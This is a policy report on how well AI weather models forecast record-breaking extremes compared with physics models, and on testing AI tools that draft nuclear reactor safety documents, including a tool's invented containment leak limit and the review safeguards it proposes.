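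$$r_{s,m} = \max_{t \in T_m} x_{s,t},$$

where $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature at time $t$ and $T_m$ contains every time in that month over the 39 years. Any temperature above the threshold in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counts as a record. The same method gives records for cold and wind.

In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record covers one grid cell at one of two times of day, so one large heat wave can produce thousands of them. The thresholds are monthly, so a mild January day can set a heat record even where every July is far hotter.

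Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. All three date from about 2023 and give a single forecast instead of a range.

Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at nearly every lead time up to ten days, especially in the first few days. The pattern was the same in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity.

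A model can easily win on average and lose on records, because fewer than one in a thousand temperatures in the 2020 test were heat records. Suppose an AI model has a typical error of 1.5 °C on ordinary days and 4 °C on records, while a physics model has errors of 1.6 °C and 2 °C. The AI model's overall error is

$$\sqrt{0.9991 \times 1.5^2 + 0.0009 \times 4^2} \approx 1.50,$$

against 1.60 for the physics model. The AI model still wins clearly, although its error on records is twice as large. Training usually minimizes the same kind of average, so it does little to correct errors on records.

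### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when records were broken creates what statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. A forecaster who predicts a record every day would look excellent, because the score leaves out the false alarms on other days. HRES might have scored best simply because it predicted extremes too often.

Zhang and colleagues checked in two ways whether false alarms could explain HRES's advantage. They calculated *precision*, the share of forecast records that happened, and *recall*, the share of actual records that the model forecast, at many different warning thresholds. HRES had the better trade-off between the two. They also selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast for operational use forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES had smaller errors in these cases too, so false alarms do not seem to explain its advantage.

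Selecting extreme days also affects how the errors appear to grow. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, mainly because the forecasts were increasingly too mild. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an implicit cap on the forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data. Physics equations have no such cap, because they apply equally whether or not a record is broken.

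Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, show that even a perfect forecaster could produce this pattern. Like the deterministic emulators, the 2023 models aim at the average of the possible outcomes. If $\mu$ is that average, $Z$ the actual temperature and $u$ the threshold for selecting a case, then

$$E[\mu - Z \mid Z > u] = \mu - E[Z \mid Z > u] < 0.$$

Suppose the correct forecast is 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. When the temperature passes 40 °C, it averages 41.1 °C, so the forecast looks 3.1 °C too low even though nothing caps it. When the temperature passes 42 °C, the forecast looks 4.7 °C too low.

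Growing underprediction is therefore weak evidence of a failure to extrapolate. But selection alone does not explain why HRES did better. If each HRES forecast were a random draw from the same range of outcomes, the forecasts would be too low by the same amount on average, and their typical error would be larger.

The choice of reference data is a more likely explanation for heat. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against its own *analysis*, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, keeping the forecasts and the ERA5 records fixed and changing only the reference. The table gives typical errors for forecasts of records made two days ahead.

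| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

The usual practice would compare 0.87 for HRES with 1.42 for GraphCast. GraphCast does better when both models are scored against ERA5, but HRES does better when both are scored against the HRES analysis. HRES also did better when Zhang and colleagues tested the operational version of GraphCast against that analysis. Their result deserves some weight because GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned that version on HRES analyses that included the test year. The ranking of the 2023 models is therefore unsettled for heat. For wind, HRES had the smaller error on observed records with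 either reference, which points to a real weakness in the AI models.

### Errors that coincide

Zhang and colleagues also recorded, for every cell and time, whether each model forecast a record. These results were positively correlated across the AI models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to fail on the same events. The correlation alone does not prove this, since accurate models would also agree. But all three models underpredicted records, and their shared training data is an obvious common cause. If ERA5 has few examples of some kind of storm, every model trained on it has the same gap. The models' training also rewards similar behavior, so a second AI forecast may add little independent evidence.

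### Newer models that forecast a range

*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the study, describing the tested models as an "older generation". Newer probabilistic models produce an ensemble of possible outcomes, so a record can appear in some members even when the average stays below it. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 contradict that expectation for heat.

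*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. It compares them with ECMWF's physics ensemble, both as issued and after a standard statistical correction. The main measure is the Brier score, the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if the record was broken and 0 otherwise. The average covers every day, so false alarms worsen the score.

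| Measure for heat records | Physics ensemble | Corrected physics ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The AI models also outperformed the physics ensemble when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the record temperatures at these stations were higher than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Forecasts for a whole grid cell can miss the local temperature peaks that a substation has to withstand.

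Wessel and colleagues defined records using data through 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, so its training data may have included temperatures above some of those records. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by defining records over 1979–2021. They tested WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast and two other probabilistic models, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. Their score measures only the part of each forecast beyond the record and penalizes false alarms.

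Measured against ERA5, all four AI models forecast temperature records better than the physics ensemble. Two days ahead, the improvement was 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, it was 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. On wind records two days ahead, three models were 16–19% better than the ensemble, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. Measured against the HRES analysis, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage for heat just above the old record.

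About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records two days ahead came from days when no record fell, because it gave records a lower probability on those days. Fewer false alarms save money and help people take warnings seriously, but when a record did fall, WeatherNext 2's full forecast was about 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. The other three models improved on both kinds of day.

These studies provide one year of evidence that probabilistic AI can forecast record heat at least as well as a leading physics ensemble. They provide much less evidence about the most extreme cases, because only 28 readings in the second study were more than two local standard deviations above the old record, and some of those probably came from the same heat wave.

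### Storms, rain and weather that is new only locally

Heat is a relatively easy test, because temperature varies smoothly over large areas. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 journal papers, not including the two October studies. It finds that physics models still forecast record-breaking events, and the intensity of very severe ones, better than AI models do. AI models forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones better but tend to make the storms too weak. In December 2022, a cold front on the US High Plains lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted its timing and location better than operational physics models, but they did not reproduce the sharp drop, so a utility relying on them would have known when heating demand would jump but not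 how suddenly.

The evidence on rain is mixed. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025) reports that AI models predicted roughly the right amount of rain for the city's rainstorms of early August 2025, while ECMWF's physics model mostly predicted 50–70 mm a day, which was far too little. But every AI model tested in *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) produced too few days with more than 50 mm of rain in the South Asian monsoon.

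The best-known success is GraphCast's forecast, eight days ahead, of the storm that hit the United Arab Emirates in April 2024. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's rain. The storm's rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in GraphCast's training data. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the forecast's success to *translocation*, meaning that the model had learned from similar storms in other regions and applied the pattern to Dubai.

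In a related experiment, researchers trained FourCastNet, another AI weather model, on data with strong tropical cyclones removed from every region, and it then struggled to predict Category 5 storms. A local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than it appears, because a global model may have been trained on similar weather elsewhere. Events with no close match anywhere in the training data pose the greater danger.

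### Ten thousand years of simulated weather

Forecasts help utilities prepare for the next week, but designers of dams and nuclear plants need to know the daily rainfall to expect only once in 10,000 years or more. They cannot estimate this directly from a century of measurements. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has worked on very large AI-generated ensembles for both purposes.

With department funding, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) generated a huge ensemble of forecasts of past weather, described in *Huge Ensembles Part II*. Messori and colleagues report that ensembles of this kind flagged extreme weather about as reliably as ECMWF's but were 12 to 18 hours behind in overall skill.

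In *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, Paciorek and Cooley (2025) ran the ACE2 emulator from 12 starting points. Each run repeated the sea temperatures and other outside conditions of 2001–2022 forty times, giving 10,560 simulated years in total. Each 880-year run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor. In many places the wettest simulated day exceeded anything in ERA5, so the emulator does produce values beyond its training data.

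To estimate even rarer rainfall, they kept the 499 wettest days in each US grid cell and fitted a standard formula for extremes. If $u$ is the threshold those days exceed, the chance that such a day also exceeds a larger amount $x$ is

$$P(X > x \mid X > u) = \left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail, which is heavy and has no upper limit when $\xi$ is positive but ends at a fixed maximum rainfall when $\xi$ is negative. The common practice of fitting only the wettest day of each year gave estimates that were much too high, because many of those days were not extreme enough to represent the tail. With the higher threshold, the standard error was generally below 15% of the estimate, even for most million-year events.

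That percentage covers only *sampling error*, the uncertainty from having a limited number of simulated years. If $b$ is the emulator's own bias and $s^2/N$ the sampling variance after $N$ years, then

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}.$$

Simulating more years reduces the second term but does not change $b$. Suppose a dangerous storm occurs ten times in 10,000 years on average in reality, but only five times in the emulator. A simulation of 1,000 years would give about 5 ± 7 storms per 10,000 years, a range that includes the true rate of ten. A million years would give 5.0 ± 0.2, which excludes it, and an engineer who relied on that narrow error bar could build too small a spillway.

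Small errors in the tail's shape parameter, $\xi$, have large effects on estimates of extreme rainfall. Suppose the threshold is 10 cm of rain in a day and $\sigma$ is 2 cm. With 499 such days in 10,560 years, the once-in-100,000-years amount is about 37 cm if $\xi$ is 0.1 but only 21 cm if $\xi$ is −0.1. Paciorek and Cooley found negative values of $\xi$ in 56% of cells, whereas earlier studies of rainfall generally found positive ones. The earlier studies may have used thresholds that were too low, or the emulator's tail may be too light, and simulating more years cannot show which explanation is right.

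The emulator may misrepresent extreme weather. The related SamudrACE-E3SMv3 produced too few of the heaviest tropical downpours. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) reports that a different climate emulator has larger biases at higher extremes because rarer events provide less training signal. Berkeley Lab's *Using Machine Learning-based Weather Model Emulators to Quantify Weather Extremes* (2026) calls it a "critical assumption" that the emulator mimics real weather well. Paciorek and Cooley did not test that assumption in depth, and they treated the climate as stable, so a designer would need further work to estimate extremes in a warmer climate.

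### What energy planners should require

A planner choosing an AI forecast should ask for its results on unprecedented events, separately from its average score. The results should cover each hazard that matters to the equipment, since skill in forecasting heat is weak evidence of skill in forecasting wind. They should include missed records and false alarms, and use measurements from nearby stations as well as gridded data. For events that are new everywhere, developers can remove the strongest examples from the training data, retrain the model and test it on them. Like leaving out a season, this tests only the model's design, not the trained version in use, but few other tests can distinguish extrapolation beyond the training data from translocation of events seen elsewhere.

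Planners should also keep a physics model running alongside the AI models. Zhang and colleagues recommended this, and Fischer told Tandon that their results were a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. Although the newer studies weaken the claim that physics models are more accurate on record heat, planners still need a second method that can fail for different reasons, particularly for wind. The physics forecast should be corrected, since a simple statistical correction reduced its missed heat records to about the AI models' level.

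Forecasters can also combine AI and physics models. For the July 2023 floods in North China, researchers fed Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast into a regional physics model. Messori and colleagues report that this gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physics model supplied the large-scale forecast.

When the forecasts disagree, which one to follow depends on the cost of acting. If protection costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$, acting is worthwhile when the event's probability exceeds $C/L$. A utility that can spend $50,000 on standby repair crews to prevent $1 million in losses should act when the probability is above 5%. In a comparison that Messori and colleagues describe, HRES was more valuable when protection was cheap, because it caught more extremes, while ECMWF's own AI model was more valuable when protection was expensive,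 because it gave fewer false alarms.

Agreement among AI models deserves less weight than it seems to. If $k$ models each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

If three models had independent errors of 2 °C, their average would have an error of 1.2 °C. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would have an error of 1.9 °C, and adding more such models could not bring it below 1.8 °C. A physics model should have less in common with them, but ECMWF's is not fully independent either, because ECMWF used an older version of it to produce ERA5.

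## AI-drafted safety documents for nuclear reactors

A nuclear safety document mostly describes reactors that do not exist yet and accidents that engineers hope will never happen, so reviewers have to check it against design records, calculations and regulations rather than observations. Language models can write such documents quickly, and the department has begun to test them. In the most detailed test, at Idaho National Laboratory, safety analysts expected an AI draft to halve their work. But when the same tool described the containment building, it gave a leak limit nearly twice the actual one.

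### The department's nuclear safety rule

The department's nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, requires a *documented safety analysis* for every departmental nuclear facility above a certain hazard level. The analysis covers hazards, possible accidents and controls. The rule applies to department staff, contractors and anyone else whose activities may affect a facility's safety, according to DOE's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), which amended it. This includes people who supply services, so the rule could plausibly cover a company that supplies drafting software.

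Contractors run most of the laboratories. The contractor responsible for a facility has to define the work, analyze its hazards, place the facility in a hazard category, write the safety analysis and establish the controls. The category depends on how much radioactive material the facility holds and how much harm it could do. Category 1 is the most hazardous, and category 3 is the least hazardous that still needs a safety analysis. For a new reactor, the contractor first writes a preliminary safety analysis of the design, then a fuller one before it starts operating.

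The rule also requires the contractor to check whether a change raises an *unreviewed safety question*, for example because it could make an accident more likely or more severe. If it does, DOE must approve the change before the contractor makes it. Since 2020, DOE has not had to approve each annual update of the analysis, because it should already have approved the important changes one by one. DOE acknowledged that this makes the screening of changes more important. If a drafting tool alters a limit while rewriting a chapter for the annual update, the contractor might not screen the change, because nobody proposed it.

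### Authorization and licensing

The department can authorize reactors for its own limited purposes, such as demonstrating a new design. But a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial reactor, as the law firm Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains. A developer may therefore write one set of safety documents for the department and another for the commission.

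The two processes are moving closer together. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants use data from reactor demonstrations at the energy and defense departments, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026). Applicants can now cite an earlier authorization as evidence that a design performs its safety functions. They must still show how the authorization satisfies NRC regulations and address any changes in the design, hazards, site or assumptions. But the rule carries out a presidential order that tells the NRC to review only new risks, not those the department has already addressed.

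This is reasonable for a design that the department has built and tested, because a working reactor is much better evidence than a document. *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026) reported that the commission's staff may also observe the department's reviews and ask questions. But the change removes some protection against errors in the documents. A mistake that the department's reviewers miss could enter the license application as settled, and the commission's reviewers would have less reason to look for it.

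### What NQA-1 requires

NQA-1 is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality assurance standard for nuclear facilities. Part 830 has its own short list of quality criteria, which contractors commonly meet by following NQA-1. Under the standard, authorized people review and approve each document before anyone uses it, everybody works from the current revision, and the organization keeps records of who did what. Design work has to be verified by a competent person who did not do the original work.

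For software that performs design calculations, engineers can either test the program in advance or verify its results each time they use it. They must also control its versions and correct reported errors. Testing in advance suits a heat-transfer code, which gives the same output for the same input until someone changes the code. The wording and sometimes the facts in a language model's output vary from run to run, and the vendor may replace the model, so engineers must verify every output instead.

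An AI drafting tool chooses numbers that go into the safety document, which is a reason to test it to this standard even though nobody tests word processors that way.

### The evaluation that Idaho proposed

The National Reactor Innovation Center, a department program based at Idaho, helps companies demonstrate new reactors. It planned its evaluation around DOME, a test facility inside the containment building of an old experimental reactor. DOME can host reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat, and the department had already approved a preliminary safety analysis that people wrote for it. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, proposed the following steps:

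1. Review the tool's requirements and its limits on prompts, source documents and outputs.
2. Generate the DOME analysis from uploaded design documents, in the same format as the approved one.
3. Generate it again from a central database that records how items in those documents relate to one another.
4. Generate it a third time from individual design values in the project's own live databases. The laboratory calls this connection a *digital thread*.
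5. Check the results for facts, units, terminology and completeness, see whether repeated runs give the same content, and try prompts that the source documents cannot answer.
6. Ask nuclear safety analysts to score the AI version against the approved one with a checklist. None of them may have worked on the approved version.
7. Generate the analysis in a different format and ask department staff to review it as if a contractor had submitted it.

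The case study would succeed if the document met the department's criteria for real submissions. This is a strong design, with a benchmark, independent judges and a pass mark. Its main omission is a way to measure how many errors the reviewers miss.

### One chapter of a safety analysis

The case study in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) was much smaller than the plan. The team generated only the first chapter, which describes the plant and site and summarizes the safety case, and assumed that DOME held a hypothetical high-temperature gas reactor. The source documents included descriptions of the containment, ventilation, core, cooling and control systems, along with hazard evaluations, an analysis of how equipment could fail, and industry guidance on the format.

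The case study used a new format from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, that had no public examples. The approved DOME analysis followed an older format with a very different structure, so the two documents could not be compared section by section. The case study also reports no mock review by the department, so it cannot show whether the document would have met the success criterion in the original plan.

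The tool was an unfinished Microsoft product for drafting permit documents. It used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software first splits the source documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user requests a section, the software finds the chunks that best match the request and gives them to a language model, which writes the text. Several AI agents divided the research, writing and review.

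The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, because only older models were available in the government's secure cloud. The team gave the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, to two newer chatbots, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored each result from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
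|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning and units | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Tracing and citation of sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The most serious error concerned the containment building, which limits the release of radioactive gas in an accident. Its leak limit in the design document is 5,500 cubic centimeters per second at a set test pressure. Both chatbots gave this limit correctly, but the Microsoft tool gave 10,500, a number that appears in none of the source documents. If the mistake reached the final analysis, a building that leaked 9,000 cubic centimeters per second in a test would pass, although that is 64% more than the design allows. The incorrect limit has the right units and a believable size, so a reviewer who did not check the source could easily accept it.

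ChatGPT left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically, and still scored 5 for factual correctness, because the score covers only what the text includes. An average of four scores can hide this kind of omission. A minimum score for each measure would make more sense for a safety document, so that good citations cannot make up for omitting the shutdown system.

Even the top-scoring answer, written by Claude, contains an apparent inconsistency. It describes a protection system with "2-out-of-4" voting, which shuts the reactor down when any two of four channels detect a problem, but the same passage describes only three channels, A, B and C. The mismatch may come from the source documents for this hypothetical design, or a fourth channel may exist elsewhere. A careful reviewer would want to know which, but the case study presents the passage as a good example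 without commenting on the mismatch.

These scores come from one section and one team's judgment, so they are weak evidence of how often each model makes mistakes. But they suggest that much of the tool's trouble came from its old model. The government cloud was due to retire GPT-4o at the end of March 2026, a month after the case study appeared, and all three models now have stronger successors.

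### How the retrieval settings changed the text

The team then varied the settings that control which source text the model receives, changing one at a time and comparing the new text with a standard version of the same section. Chunk sizes are in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word.

| Setting | Standard | Lowest value tried | Highest value tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 1,200 | 300: detailed on the reactor building, thin on other structures | 2,400: repeated a section almost word for word |
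| Overlap between chunks | 180 | 0: did not reliably reach the later structures | 360: repeated the introduction |
| Chunks from each document | 4 | 1: generic text with few specifics | 8: more detail, but left blanks such as "[Facility Name]" |
| Minimum relevance of a chunk | 80% | 20%: plausible features with no clear source | 100%: lost the wind and snow loads |

The relevance result matters most for safety. At a low threshold, the tool described backup control centers and spare equipment that are common at nuclear plants but that it could not clearly tie to this design. At the strictest threshold, it stayed close to the sources but left out some real design values. The standard setting of 80% kept those values and followed the expected outline.

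For most of these settings, the team generated only one version per value. Because the model's output varies between runs, some of the differences may be due to chance. They repeated the test three times only for the number of neighboring chunks included with each match. With two neighbors, the text contained notes such as "Dimensions to be confirmed", followed by a document number. Sinha Roy and colleagues counted these notes as a loss of quality. That is right for a finished document, but a draft that marks a missing dimension is far safer than one that invents it.

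### What the safety analysts found

Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. They found several kinds of error, and the team could explain most of them.

| Error | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Features of other reactors | Boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which this design does not rely on | Model drew on general knowledge |
| Values from other reactors | Output of 600 megawatts | Model drew on typical gas reactors |
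| Missing information | Few numbers, no tables or figures | Incomplete design, and software that could not read tables or images |
| Repetition and inconsistency | Same acronyms defined again and again | Check of the whole document was not working |
| Stray text | Prompt instructions and conversations between agents | Agents reached their limit on turns |

An expert would spot the 600 megawatts at once because it is 30 times what DOME can hold. The boric acid would also stand out, since it is used to control water-cooled reactors. Errors like the leakage limit are more dangerous because they look normal.

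The analysts still considered the chapter a useful start and estimated that it could save about 50% of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues conclude that the chapter was "an acceptable technical first draft". Nobody timed analysts finishing the AI draft against analysts writing the chapter from scratch, so the authors go too far when they at one point describe the saving as "validated" by expert review. The estimate also extends from one introductory chapter to a whole analysis, and later chapters contain the accident analyses, where a correct draft is harder to write and check. However, people without specialist safety training produced this draft using an old model, so a better team and a newer model might save more time.

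The laboratory plans to use the tool next on LOTUS, another reactor test bed, "to the maximum extent practicable". It also wants a standard way to evaluate AI-written nuclear documents, including how often they contain invented content and how accurately they link to sources. It would be better to have that standard before relying on the tool for a real project. If work on LOTUS starts first, the laboratory can at least record every correction and how long it took, which would replace the 50% estimate with a measurement.

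### A 208-page draft in a day

A month after the Idaho case study, the department announced a faster result from Gordian, a product of the start-up Everstar. Everstar used it to convert the preliminary safety analysis of the same generic gas reactor into part of a commercial license application. DOE's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) reports that Gordian produced a 208-page document in one day, compared with the four to six weeks a team would typically need. Idaho, Argonne and Microsoft also took part.

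The task was easier than Idaho's in one respect, because the main inputs were safety documents that experts had already written. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identifies the output as chapter 5 of an application and describes how Gordian produced it. The system also retrieves source text before writing, and it had access to federal regulations and the commission's public document library. Experts wrote instructions that told it to state only what it could cite, listed the requirements each section had to meet, and explained how to check its work. The one-day figure does not appear to include those experts' time.

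An expert then checked the document for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it consistent with a "Revision 0" document, meaning a first issue that later revisions will correct. The department praised the document's "quality, rigor, and depth", but it has not published an error count or a score, and one expert's review is weak evidence for that praise.

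The tool also flagged information that a license application would need but that the source documents lacked. The spokesperson attributed the draft's incompleteness to these gaps, since preliminary analyses are incomplete by nature. Finding gaps may be the most valuable thing the tool did, because people can miss them through several rounds of review. Evaluators would need to know how many gaps the tool missed, as well as how many it found, to judge how well it does this.

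The review exposed one technical weakness in the tool, which sometimes confused a quantity's safety limit with its normal operating range. Suppose a reactor normally runs with coolant at 6 to 7 megapascals and must never exceed 8. If the document gives 8 as the top of the normal range, operators could run the plant with no safety margin. Both the limit and the normal range are in the source documents, so to catch this mistake, a check has to confirm what a number means as well as find a match for it.

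Everstar's chief executive spoke of accelerating regulatory review, and a Microsoft vice president described the technology as secure and scalable, but the demonstration did not test these claims. It used openly available documents outside the secure system that real applications would require, and no regulator reviewed the result. According to the department's article, Gordian's design ensures that its output is "computed and verified, not inferred". This is a description of the product, not a finding from the demonstration, and it fits poorly with the confusion over safety limits.

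The department's article also cites an Idaho study for the potential to cut both writing time and regulatory review by up to 50% while improving accuracy. Idaho's original proposal listed these as possible benefits. The case study gave an estimate only for writing time and found no evidence that AI improved accuracy over a human author.

The department plans to build an AI agent that checks drafts against the commission's guidance, a scoring guide for grading confidence in Gordian's output, and a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies. It also wants to run a pilot using approved safety analyses from willing developers and set up a formal working group with the commission. Later uses could include drafting NQA-1 compliance documents. AI would then be drafting the evidence that a quality program works, so an auditor would need to check that people had done what the documents describe.

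### AI in the commission's reviews

The commission is also adopting AI. According to NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, as of January 2026 staff had SimplifAI, an in-house tool for finding and generating text, and Microsoft's Copilot for routine work. The commission was still testing or acquiring OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and a shared government service that provides several models. The commission says AI does not replace professional judgment or legal interpretation.

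An NRC presentation lists further uses of AI planned for 2026 in licensing, inspections and *acceptance reviews*, which decide whether an application is complete enough to examine, and mentions pilot AI agents. In September the commission's AI chief, Caroline Carusone, said the agency must achieve any gains without harming the quality or independence of its decisions, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

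It is harder to judge whether a safety review is independent when the applicant and the regulator use similar software. Idaho's drafting tool ran on an OpenAI model, and the commission has been testing OpenAI's models too. The commission says its test involves drafting and summarizing non-sensitive information, so there is no indication that the same model has both written and approved a safety analysis. The department's planned checking agent is a more immediate concern, because a developer could easily build it on the same model as the drafting tool.

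Suppose two checks each miss a fraction $m$ of the errors in a draft, and that their misses have correlation $\rho$. The fraction that gets past both is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.75, 16% get past both, so the second check catches only a fifth of what the first one missed.

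Using a different model helps only with errors that come from the model itself. Two models from different companies would share an error if both relied on the same mistaken report in the commission's library, or if their retrieval software could not read the table that contains the right value. People are not fully independent either, because a reviewer who reads "10,500" in a fluent paragraph before opening the design document is more likely to accept it than one who looks up the limit first.

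### Speed and its costs

Supporters of AI drafting make a strong case that much of the present work is clerical. The department says that licensing involves repeated manual reviews and minor corrections that can take years. Sinha Roy and colleagues cite the commission's review of NuScale's small reactor, which took more than 250,000 staff hours and covered about two million pages. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) projects that AI could cut the time for such reviews by 65% and the labor by up to 77%. An NRC official said in June that AI was already shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

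Reviews can also get faster for reasons other than AI. The commission finished its review of a construction permit for the reactor developer TerraPower in 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which favors advanced reactors. Measuring AI's effect on review times requires separating it from the effects of new rules, better applications and more staff.

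AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) questions the gains companies claim for AI-written licensing documents. It also warns of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms they want to power their data centers. Schedule pressure adds to the concern, because the presidential order directs the commission to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its licensing decisions. Reuters noted criticism that the administration was reducing the commission's independence. The commission also expects many more applications, and *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, GAO, calls on it to assess its staffing needs better.

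Faster drafting can make this pressure worse by moving work from writers to reviewers. If a fraction $d$ of the total effort goes into writing, AI saves a fraction $s$ of that, and the remaining effort grows by a fraction $r$, the net saving is

$$ds - (1-d)r.$$

If writing takes 40% of the effort and review the other 60%, using AI to halve the writing effort would save 20% of the total. That saving would fall to 5% if review took a quarter longer because errors were harder to find, and would disappear if review took a third longer. Longer documents would also add review time. The NuScale review averaged about seven and a half minutes a page, so an applicant who submitted 10% more pages than NuScale because AI made them easier to write would add about 25,000 hours at that pace.

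Fatigue is likely to make reviewers work more slowly or miss more errors. At three pages an hour, one person would need nearly nine working days to check Everstar's 208 pages thoroughly. Correcting obvious faults keeps a reviewer alert, but a better model leaves fewer of them, and someone who has read 150 sound pages may not check a number on the next page. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that the same reviewer will catch the same share of errors as drafts improve.

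### A record for each safety claim

Given the errors in these tests, a practical approach would be to keep a separate record for every claim that affects safety. The record for the containment limit could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Containment leaks less than 5,500 cubic centimeters a second at test pressure |
| Source | Design document, with revision and section |
| Draft | Tool, model version, settings and date |
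| Discrepancy | Draft had 10,500, source has 5,500 |
| Resolution | Corrected, and every other use of the limit checked |
| Responsible person | Named safety analyst |

Each citation has to be specific enough for a reviewer to find the source passage in a minute or two, so a document number alone is not enough when the document runs to hundreds of pages. The cited source may still not support the claim, so an ordinary program should compare each cited number with the original. It would be better for the software to insert design values directly from the project's database and leave the language model to write only the text around them, which Idaho's digital thread could make possible. But an approved analysis must not change automatically when the database does, so the contractor needs to freeze the approved values and screen each later change under Part 830.

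Someone who did not prepare the draft should do the main check. For the most important limits, that person should look up the source before reading the AI's version. An AI checker can supplement this check, preferably using a different model and retrieval software from those used for the draft. The laboratory can measure how well the checks work by planting known errors. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, they are catching about 80%. If they also find 40 real errors, the draft probably contained about 50, so around ten remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so they should include plausible but wrong numbers and swapped limits as well as obvious errors, such as boric acid in a gas reactor. The laboratory must also list every planted error in the record and remove them all before the document goes to the department.

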